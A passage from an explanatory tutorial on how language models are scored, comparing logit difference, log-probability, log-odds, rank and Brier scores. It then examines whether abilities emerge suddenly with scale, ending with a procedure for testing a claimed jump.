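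The derivatives assume that only one logit moves, whereas a real change to a model moves many. For small changes,

$$\Delta \log p(c) \approx \Delta z_c - \sum_{v \in V} p(v) \, \Delta z_v$$

so the log-probability of the correct token $c$ rises when its logit gains more than the probability-weighted average. In the earlier toy example, "Mary" can gain because something promotes "Mary" or because something suppresses "the". Heimersheim and Nanda call the second case inhibition and warn that log-probability doesn't distinguish it from the first, although the two probably have different mechanisms. The correct token's own logit has the reverse defect, since it misses inhibition completely. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four options.

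### Three models and one prompt

The next table has invented results for three models on the same prompt. Every token it doesn't list has a probability below 0.10.

| Model | Correct token | Foil | Third token | Log-probability | Rank | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.30** | 0.31 | – | **−1.20** | 2 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | −2.30 | **1** | 0.69 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −1.61 | 2 | **3.00** |

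Model A is best by probability, model C is best by logit difference, and only model B is accurate over the whole vocabulary. If the only candidates are the correct token and the foil, B and C are both accurate and A is not.

Each result is useful for a different purpose. Sampling one token produces the correct one most often with A, while greedy decoding produces it only with B. C separates the correct token from the foil by the largest factor, 20, but usually outputs some other token.

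The choice of pass criterion also changes which models succeed. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), which scores models of several sizes on every token of a reference answer, counts a token as a pass if it has rank 1. It also considers two alternative criteria, a rank of 5 or better and a probability of at least 0.5. The correct token meets the first alternative in all three models and the second in none of them. Any token with a probability above 0.5 has rank 1, but B shows that a token can also have rank 1 with a low probability.

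With the third token as the foil, C's logit difference is −0.92. When there is no obvious foil, it is reasonable to compare the correct token with its strongest rival, but the strongest rival may change during an experiment. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this by using the highest-scoring wrong token from the unmodified run as the foil throughout. The logit difference then works even on prompts the model gets wrong, because it measures the effect of a modification rather than whether the answer is correct.

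Probability and log-probability put the three models in the same order. This is always true on a single prompt, because log-probability rises whenever probability does. The choice between them can only affect the size of a difference or how averages compare.

### Averaging over prompts

Suppose two models answer two prompts each, with the following probabilities for the correct token.

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability | Chance of sampling both correctly |
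|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.001 | **0.45** | −3.51 | 0.0009 |
| E | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | **−1.20** | **0.09** |

D has the higher mean probability and E the higher mean log-probability. The mean probability is the expected share of prompts a model would get right if it sampled one token for each. The mean log-probability reflects the chance of getting every prompt right, which is 100 times higher for E. This metric is more relevant when one mistake makes the whole result wrong, as in a long answer that has to match exactly.

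There is also a theoretical argument for log-probability, which comes from work on weather forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement does worse. Suppose "Mary" really does come next 60% of the time and "John" 40%. If the score is the probability given to the word that appears, a forecaster who gives "Mary" a probability of $q$ can expect

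$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

If a token occurs with probability 0.6 and a model forecasts it with probability $q$, scoring the model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome yields an expected score of $0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$. This is highest at $q = 1$, so the rule rewards false certainty. The honest forecast of 0.6 scores 0.52 on average, and a forecast of 1 scores 0.60. With log-probability as the score, the honest forecast averages −0.67 and a forecast of 0.99 averages −1.85.

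Log-probability is also the only proper score, up to rescaling, that depends solely on the probability assigned to the observed token. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) calls this property locality. An evaluator can therefore compute log-probability from the correct token's probability alone.

The log score has the drawback that a few very low probabilities on correct answers can dominate the average. A probability of zero gives a score of minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. In language model evaluation, it often doesn't. The Brier score is also strictly proper, and it is bounded. If each prompt above had two options and the probabilities were choice-normalised, D would score 1.01 and E 0.98, almost a tie.

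Propriety matters most for prompts with several reasonable continuations, because a good model should spread its probability among them. If each prompt has one right answer and the question is how often a user will see it, the mean probability is a good measure even though it is improper.

Both models have to be scored on the same prompts, whichever average an evaluator uses. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores on different sets of cases mix the skill of the forecaster with the difficulty of the cases. Weather forecasters try to correct for this by rescaling a score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, but the rescaled score is generally improper even when the original was proper.

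### Log-odds

Probability is insensitive near 0 and near 1, and log-probability is insensitive near 1. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 chat models to complete factual statements in one word while forbidding a particular word. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average. Because a word could go from likely to very unlikely, they needed a measure sensitive near both 0 and 1.

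They measured the change in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that a token comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = z - \log \sum_{v \neq t} e^{z_v}$$

The log-odds of token $t$ equal its logit $z$ minus the log of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. If those other logits stay fixed, adding any amount to $z$ adds the same amount to the log-odds. Raising a token from 99% to 99.9999% therefore increases both its logit and its log-odds by 9.22, while its probability rises by less than one percentage point and its log-probability by only 0.01. These figures use natural logarithms, but *Forbidden Facts* gives some of its figures in base 10, where the same rise in log-odds is about 4, so it helps to check the base before comparing results.

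A token's log-odds are in effect the logit difference between that token and the entire rest of the vocabulary. This is convenient when there is no natural wrong answer, but it means that log-odds also respond to irrelevant changes. The component in the first section that raised both names equally did not change their logit difference, but it raised the log-odds of "Mary" from −0.70 to 0.19. Log-odds are also not a simple sum of the components' contributions. When Wang, Wang and colleagues added up the effects of single components, the total fell short of the effect of changing them together, although the match was close for small numbers of components.

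Log-odds are also useful for statistical analysis because raw probabilities are so skewed. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) uses them for this reason when comparing a model's probabilities with how often people fill in the same word. It first adds one in a million to each probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This shrinks the differences between very small probabilities, so tokens with probabilities of one in ten million and one in a hundred million end up with almost the same log-odds, even though the first is ten times as likely.

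*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) studies how to tell whether a model saw a given example in training. It found that log-odds for the same example across many image models roughly followed a normal distribution, while probabilities and log-probabilities did not. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, switching an earlier method to log-odds raised the share of training examples it detected from 1.3% to 4.7%.

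The same work warns that computing log-odds from $p$ and $1-p$ fails when $p$ is very close to 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about three parts in a hundred million of 1 rounds to 1, so $1-p$ becomes zero. Adding up the probabilities of all the other tokens avoids this problem. If the logits are available, subtracting the largest other logit from the token's logit $z$ is simpler still. This margin is positive exactly when the token ranks first, which makes it a graded version of accuracy, whereas log-odds are positive only when the token has more than half the probability.

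Log-odds are better for measuring changes than for grading models. In the 60/40 example above, a forecaster scored by log-odds has an expected score of 0.08 for an honest forecast of 0.6 and 0.92 for a forecast of 0.99, and the expected score grows without limit as the forecast approaches 1. One extremely confident right answer can also cancel out one extremely confident wrong answer in an average.

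### What rank adds

Rank is easier than probability to compare across contexts, because some contexts have one good continuation and others have hundreds. A model that gives the right word a probability of 0.05 after "The capital of France is" has done badly. After "She picked up the", 0.05 may be the highest probability the model gives any word. In both contexts, a rank of 1 means that the model gave the word a higher probability than any other.

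Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, give the example of a correct token with probability 0.28. It may rank first, or two wrong tokens may be more probable. It can't rank lower than third, because four tokens with at least that much probability would add up to more than 1. A token with probability $p$ has a rank number of at most $1/p$, so the larger the probability, the fewer ranks are possible.

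*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain et al., 2025) describes rank as a more direct guide than probability to the token a decoding method will produce. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (Yan, Wei et al., 2025) goes further and argues that rank is the more fundamental measure of performance, because common sampling settings change the probabilities but not the order. Temperature, for example, divides every logit by a constant before the softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 2.0 to 4.0 and cuts the probability of "Mary" from 0.333 to 0.264, but "Mary" stays at rank 2. Top-k and nucleus sampling do lose part of the order, because they set the probability of every token below a cut-off to zero, which leaves those tokens tied.

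This argument is good when the evaluator sees only processed probabilities, or when one model is consistently more confident than another. It is weaker when the evaluator has the raw logits and can adjust the temperature. Confidence is also part of what makes a model useful, at least when users see sampled text.

Yan and colleagues also show that the average negative log-probability splits exactly into a term that depends only on ranks and two terms that depend on confidence. Across 32 models, the rank term followed model size more regularly than either confidence term. It was usually only slightly more regular than the full average, and on one of the three datasets it was slightly less regular for two of the three model families. The rank term is the entropy of the ranks, which measures how spread out they are, so a model that always put the correct word 500th would get a perfect score.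 The ranks themselves should therefore be reported with it.

The main weakness of rank is that it doesn't measure margins. Model B's correct token, with probability 0.10, has rank 1 whether the runner-up has 0.099 or 0.05, but in the first case a tiny change could lower its rank. Mean rank is also sensitive to outliers. If the correct token has rank 1 on 99 prompts and rank 20,000 on one, the mean is about 201. The median, or the share of prompts with the correct token in the top $k$, is usually a better summary.

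Yue and colleagues found that the top-$k$ share improved smoothly with model size for $k$ from 1 to 100, but not for $k$ of 20,000 or 30,000. The GPT-2 models they tested have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so nearly every correct token ranks in the top 30,000 regardless of the model's quality, and any remaining differences between models are probably mostly noise.

Vocabulary size also affects comparisons between models. Rank 1,000 is in the top 2.0% for GPT-2 but the top 0.7% for the smaller Qwen models, which have 151,936 tokens. *REVEAL* (2026) corrects for this by using the share of the vocabulary that ranks below a token. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, the score for a single token is

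$$\frac{N - \text{rank}}{N - 1}$$

Normalized rank runs from 0 for last place to 1 for first, and a random ordering gives 0.5 on average. Scoring above 0.5 is easy, because a common word will outrank most of the vocabulary in almost any context. The scale also barely separates the ranks that matter most. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the scores for ranks 1 and 10 differ by less than 0.0002.

A definition of rank also needs a rule for ties. Yue and colleagues count every token with at least the correct token's probability, so two tokens tied for first place both get rank 2. Yan and colleagues start ranks at zero and count only tokens with a strictly higher probability, so both get rank 0. Ties are common when software stores logits in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16, in which logits between 16 and 32 can differ only in steps of 0.125.

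### What can go wrong with a logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda compare the measures in a table, restated here for the choice between "Mary" and "John".

| Measure | Continuous | Tracks confidence linearly | Separates Mary versus John from "is it a name?" | Can rise when a patch merely breaks the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Logit of the correct token | Yes | Typically | Yes | Maybe |
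| Log-probability | Yes | Not near $p = 1$ | No | No |
| Probability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accuracy and other pass/fail measures | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" in the third column for the correct token's logit seems too generous. A component that adds 1 to the logits of both names raises the logit of "Mary" without favoring it over the other name. Heimersheim and Nanda themselves warn that a raw logit can pick up components that contribute to many tokens.

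The last column shows the main reason not to rely on the logit difference alone. In a typical patching experiment, the corrupted prompt makes the wrong name very likely. Suppose "John" starts at 0.90 and "Mary" at 0.01, a logit difference of −4.5, and the clean prompt gives +4.5. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that "John" falls to 0.02 and "Mary" to 0.005, the logit difference rises to −1.4. By the usual formula, the patch has recovered 35% of the behaviour, although "Mary" is only half as likely as before. A patch that made every token equally likely would score 50%.

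The log-probabilities of the two names show the problem, because both have fallen. For each patch, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference and the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead pairs a logit difference with the share of trials in which the top token changes. That share shows whether the effect changes the output, but it wouldn't reveal damage, since a damaged model's top token may change too.

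Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. They consider pass/fail measures better suited to confirming a hypothesis than to exploring. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* likewise argues that the logit difference reflects the success of a patch better than the share of flipped answers. A patch that cut the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.35 on every prompt would flip no answers. Zhang and Nanda found that the apparent importance of the same token positions differed depending on whether they used probability or logit difference.

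The argument for logit difference rests on how transformers add up contributions to the logits. It is convincing for tracing components inside one model, but not for comparing two models, whose logits may be on different scales, or for predicting what a user will see.

*Beyond Patching* makes a case for the *probability difference*, the correct token's probability minus the foil's. It lies between −1 and 1 and reflects how much the choice between the two tokens affects the output. Probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 give the same logit difference as 0.03 and 0.01, but the probability differences are 0.20 and 0.02. In the second case the model will nearly always write some other token, so a strong preference between these two has little effect.

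The disagreement is greater when a set of tokens counts as correct. For tasks such as completing a year with any later year, *Beyond Patching* adds up the probabilities of the correct tokens and subtracts those of the wrong ones. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living things from objects, instead averages the logits over each set and takes the difference. The paper tested a probability version but rejected it because the values bunched together. It found the average logit difference stable across models.

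These two methods can give results with opposite signs. Suppose two animate words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.0001, and two inanimate words have 0.05 each. The animate words lead by 0.5 in total probability, but their average logit is 1.9 lower because the average gives every word equal weight and the second animate word is so unlikely. The sum of probabilities is the better measure of what kind of word the model will write. The average logit is more suitable for finding a component that shifts the whole category, provided the sets contain only words that fit the sentence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* also tried averaging only the highest-scoring words in each set, to keep unlikely words from lowering the average, but preferred the full sets.

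### Matching the measure to the question

The four questions from the first section call for different measures, and each measure has a blind spot that a second one can cover.

| Question | Main measure | Check | What the check can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model output? | Accuracy over the whole vocabulary for greedy decoding; probability for sampled text | Margin over the strongest rival for greedy decoding; the spread of probabilities across prompts for sampled text | Near misses and narrow wins, or an average that hides complete failures |
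| How strongly does it favour one answer over another? | Logit difference with a fixed foil | Total probability of the two answers | A strong preference between two answers the model will rarely write |
| Which component contributed to the answer? | Logit difference, with the foil chosen before the experiment | Log-probability of each answer separately | A patch that damaged the model, or one that only suppressed the foil |
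| How do two models differ? | KL divergence for any difference in behaviour; mean log-probability on the same prompts for which is better | Share of prompts on which the top token changes; accuracy | Differences that never reach the output, or an average driven by a few prompts |

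## Testing whether an ability appears suddenly with scale

A correct token's logit can rise steadily while accuracy stays flat and then changes all at once. If this happens across a series of increasingly large models, an ability can seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score for such an ability stays near chance up to some model size and then rises well above chance.

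Three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication are typical examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Such an ability may improve gradually.

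A claim of emergence usually combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The curve is sharp.
- Nobody could have predicted the jump from smaller models.
- The larger models do the task by a different mechanism.

Wei and colleagues assert the first claim and infer the second from it. They compare the change to a phase transition in physics, which suggests the third, but they also say there are few compelling explanations for why abilities emerge.

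Wei and colleagues warned that scoring long answers by exact match may make many small improvements look like a sudden one. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, they compared the usual scores with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the right answer. The loss improved with model size even among LaMDA models whose usual scores were near chance. They still thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks and because they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which a jump would come.

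### How a steady gain becomes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the metric explains most of the reported cases. Their argument starts from the observation that a model's average loss per token tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Suppose it follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$, with constants $c > 0$ and $\alpha < 0$:

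$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The probability of getting one token right is then

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

An answer of $L$ tokens scores 1 under exact match only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

The second quantity approximates the *token edit distance*, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics behave as follows.

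| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.2% | 3.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 7.8% | 2.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.30 to 0.60 removes an average of 1.5 errors per five-token answer but adds less than 8 points of exact match. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 removes half an error but adds 26 points. The slope of $p^5$ is $5p^4$, which is about 100 times larger at 0.95 than at 0.30.

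Scaling charts usually put model size on a logarithmic axis. The formula implies that, on this axis, the curve for five tokens has exactly the same shape as the curve for one token, shifted to the right. If $\alpha$ is −0.5, so that quadrupling the size halves the loss, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right with the same probability as one. Exact match therefore delays the rise without making it steeper. The rise looks like a jump because the smaller models all lie on the flat part of the curve and there are few large models to fill in the rest.

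The GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest. With the same $\alpha$, if the 6.7-billion-parameter model had a $p$ of 0.30, the 175-billion-parameter model would have a $p$ of 0.79, and exact match would rise from 0.2% to 31% with no model in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. The approximation can be poor when errors cluster in certain questions. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and has a $p$ of 0.2 on the rest. Its average $p$ is 0.6, so the formula gives an exact match of 7.8%, but the true figure is 50%. Averaging the probability of the whole answer over questions avoids this problem because it doesn't assume independence.

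### Rescoring the same outputs

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. They gave the GPT-3 models two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose abruptly with model size, but the token edit distance of the same outputs improved gradually. Only the metric differed between the two charts, which is good evidence that it produced the abruptness. However, four models are too few to establish the shape of either curve in detail.

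"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also looked for sudden jumps across BIG-Bench as a whole. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of one, according to a score that divides a curve's total range by the median step from one model to the next. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

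That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics. If nearly all of them do, nearly all the jumps would appear under these metrics whatever the cause. The remaining 8% are only the cases annotated under other metrics, so they don't show that those abilities still appear suddenly when the metric is changed.

A more direct test was to take the tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice accuracy and rescore them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any:

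- *Reconstructing photographs.* The average error of small image-compressing networks fell smoothly with size. The share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.
- *Classifying handwritten characters.* Accuracy on single images rose steadily with the size of the network. When a network had to classify every image in a set correctly to score at all, the ability seemed to emerge.

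The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they don't show that this caused any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the ones reported so far may be a product of the analysis. They also note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. With so many combinations, a few abilities would probably look sudden by chance.

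### Zero correct answers on a small test

A test with few questions can make a weak ability look like no ability. With a $p$ of 0.3 and answers of five tokens, a model gets 0.243% of questions exactly right. The chance that it gets none right on a test of 100 questions is

$$(1 - 0.00243)^{100} \approx 0.78$$

The measured accuracy will be zero about 78% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the chance of this is still 9%, and it takes about 1,230 questions to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Measuring the accuracy to within about a fifth of its value (one standard error) would take roughly 10,000 questions.

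A model that scores zero out of 100 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. For a five-token answer, that corresponds to a per-token accuracy $p$ of 0.49. A model that gets nearly half its tokens right may therefore score the same as one that gets none right.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, all four GPT-3 models scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies. New arithmetic questions are easy to generate, but many benchmarks have a fixed set. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

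Multiple-choice accuracy can also hide small improvements. With four options, guessing gives 25% on average, and on 100 questions the standard error is 4.3 points, so a model with a true accuracy of 29% is hard to distinguish from one that guesses at random. The probability a model assigns to the correct option is usually a more sensitive measure.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that users often need an answer that is exactly right. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, so a model that gets nine digits right instead of eight is little help. Wei and colleagues consider exact match the only sensible metric for tasks such as unscrambling the letters of a word. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, convert their continuous scores back to accuracy at the end because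 people usually care about accuracy.

This reply is right about usefulness, but it doesn't conflict with the argument about metrics, because a gradual improvement in a model's per-token probabilities can make the model useful quite suddenly. The reply supports the claim that the exact-match curve is sharp, but it gives no reason to think the jump was unpredictable or that a new mechanism appeared.

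Wei and colleagues' stronger reply, from their original paper, was that on three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers, jumps appeared under every available metric, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for partly correct answers. But a metric that gives partial credit can still be far from linear in the per-token error rate. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE fell sharply when that rate rose from 0.05 to 0.10.

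The most detailed evidence of a real threshold comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against loss on the training text instead of model size, models of different sizes fell on the same curve.

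Scores improved steadily from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

The Brier score improved before the loss reached the threshold, but the paper argues that this was not progress on the task. If each of the four options is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so an improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 only means that a model has stopped being confident without reason. The models did not score below 0.75 until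 the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the LaMDA result. The four tasks in that chart have two, two, four and five options. Judging by the values, Schaeffer and colleagues appear to have divided each Brier score by the number of options. If they did, only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing. A smooth Brier curve therefore does not show that the small models were getting better at choosing the right answer.

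This is a good objection, and it means every continuous score needs a chance baseline. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump, since scores climb gradually after the threshold. They also did not test GSM8K with a continuous metric, so exact match may explain why improvement starts late on that benchmark. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokeniser.

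The threshold on MMLU might only mark the point where models learn to match option letters to answers, but Du and colleagues have some evidence against this. Performance on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start, and they think MMLU differs because its questions are harder.

Wu and Lo tested 56 models with a score based on the choice-normalised probability of the correct option. The jump in performance became a smooth curve on questions in Persian but stayed sharp on MMLU and a multiple-choice version of arithmetic.

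To explain why average performance stays flat before it rises with scale, one study sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first got worse as models grew and then improved. On easy questions, it first improved, then got worse, then improved again. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out in the average until performance was improving on both hard and easy questions. One of the hard questions asks where heat "doesn't flow". The smaller models gave a probability of 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct option.

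Cancellation is a plausible reason for a flat average, but the sorting may have exaggerated it. Wu and Lo defined difficulty by the scores of the same small models whose trends they plotted. If models became more confident but no more accurate as they grew, they would appear to improve on the questions they happened to guess right and to get worse on the rest. Wu and Lo would have labelled the first group easy. Using one set of small models to sort the questions and another to plot the trends would test this.

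### Identical training runs with different outcomes

Most charts of ability against scale show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models at each size, differing only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

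At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned to add longer numbers and one of models that had not. As models grew, the share in the successful cluster and the average accuracy both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

This can be misleading. Suppose a researcher trains one model at each of four sizes, with success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. There is a 54% chance that the results will show a clean jump, with every model failing up to some size and every larger one succeeding. The size at which the jump appears depends on chance.

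Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and still found two clusters, so the clusters are not an artefact of exact match. They also tested larger models by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models to random values and training them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random resets per mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near 0% and others 25% or more. The log-probabilities split in the same way. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better.

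In this experiment, a score near zero meant that the model had not learned to answer in the required format. Some of the split therefore reflects whether the model produced a letter at all, rather than whether it knew the answer. Resetting two layers is also only a substitute for training a large model from scratch many times, which would be extremely expensive. How much outcomes vary between seeds at the largest scales remains uncertain.

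These results count partly against both sides. A continuous metric does not always remove a jump, because a single model may either learn a skill or fail to learn it. The size at which one series of models jumps also may not be the smallest size at which the skill can be learned. In the addition experiment, one-layer models failed at every width, and highly successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, at three layers, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes.

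### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

A sharp curve may be predictable. If the probability per token follows a known trend, $p^L$ predicts the exact-match score of a model that nobody has trained yet, but it magnifies small errors in the trend. For a five-token answer, a forecast of 0.80 per token gives an exact-match score of 33%, while 0.85 gives 44%. Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to forecast because it also depends on how much probability goes to each wrong option.

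Wu and Lo tried to forecast jumps using only models below the threshold. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this predicted the rise better than the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy. If the method holds up, it was an overstatement to call these jumps unpredictable.

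Wu and Lo's forecast depended on results from the larger models it was meant to predict. They located each threshold by eye on charts that included those models, and chose the shapes of their curves to suit patterns they had already seen. Someone working before the larger models existed would not have known where to stop fitting or which shape to use. In a convincing test, researchers would publish the forecast before seeing the larger models' results.

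*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to that by testing forecasts on later models. It used Open LLM Leaderboard results to estimate the highest accuracy that models could reach on various tasks, then evaluated newer models, including some from late 2025. The estimated ceilings held on every task except the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark, where several models exceeded them. This is evidence that the best scores across a large population of models are fairly predictable. It is weaker evidence about sudden jumps, because a model could go from chance to just under the ceiling without contradicting the forecast.

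### Did the mechanism change?

Rescoring outputs cannot answer this question, because it shows nothing about how the model produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Much of this evidence concerns changes during the training of a single model, not differences between finished models of different sizes.

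One clear example of an ability appearing suddenly during training involves *induction heads*, components that let a model continue a repeated pattern. After seeing "A B C A B", a model with induction heads can predict "C" by looking back at the first "A B". A continuous score for this kind of ability is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, which measures how much the extra context helps. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, this score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The induction heads formed during the same period, while the overall loss had only a small bump.

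Timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained the ability, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models gained it earlier. This is very strong evidence for a change of mechanism because it combines a continuous measure, an identified component and an experiment that changed how easily that component forms.

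*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) connects such changes to differences between seeds. It followed Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, and found that some abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when the model learned the attention patterns the task required. But Barez and colleagues also cite a comparison of training runs in which most abilities emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. How random the timing is may depend on the ability.

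A jump in behaviour can also occur without a jump inside the model. In some small models trained on modular arithmetic, accuracy on new problems stays near chance until long after the model has memorised its training examples, then rises sharply. Researchers who examined these models found that the components for the general solution had been growing gradually throughout the flat period. Barez and colleagues describe other experiments in which many attention heads each changed smoothly but their combined effect was sharp. So whether a performance curve is sharp or smooth doesn't show whether the model changed suddenly inside.

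New metrics designed to detect sudden changes can also make smooth improvement look sudden. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. They report a transition in statistics such as the number of correctly spelled words, with no corresponding change in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if all its characters are correct, so the word count is an exact-match metric over several tokens, and smooth improvement per character could produce much the same curve.

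### A procedure for testing a claimed jump

The table lists results that would count for or against each claim.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The curve is sharp | The jump remains under a continuous metric with a chance baseline, on a large test and across several seeds | The same outputs improve gradually under another metric, or small models score above chance on a larger test |
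| The jump was unpredictable | Forecasts made in advance from smaller models fail | A forecast made in advance gives the right size and height |
| The mechanism changed | A component forms at the same time as the ability, and preventing or hastening its formation does the same to the ability | The components change gradually throughout, or the ability appears without them |

A researcher with access to the models' probabilities could test a claimed jump as follows.

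1. *State the claim.* Specify which of the three claims is at issue and whether scale means parameters, training compute, training tokens or loss.

2. *Rescore the same outputs.* For written answers, compute exact match, the number of wrong tokens and the log-probability of the whole correct answer. For multiple choice, compute accuracy, the choice-normalised probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Uniform guessing among $k$ options gives a Brier score of $1 - 1/k$, and only a score below that is evidence of knowledge about the questions.

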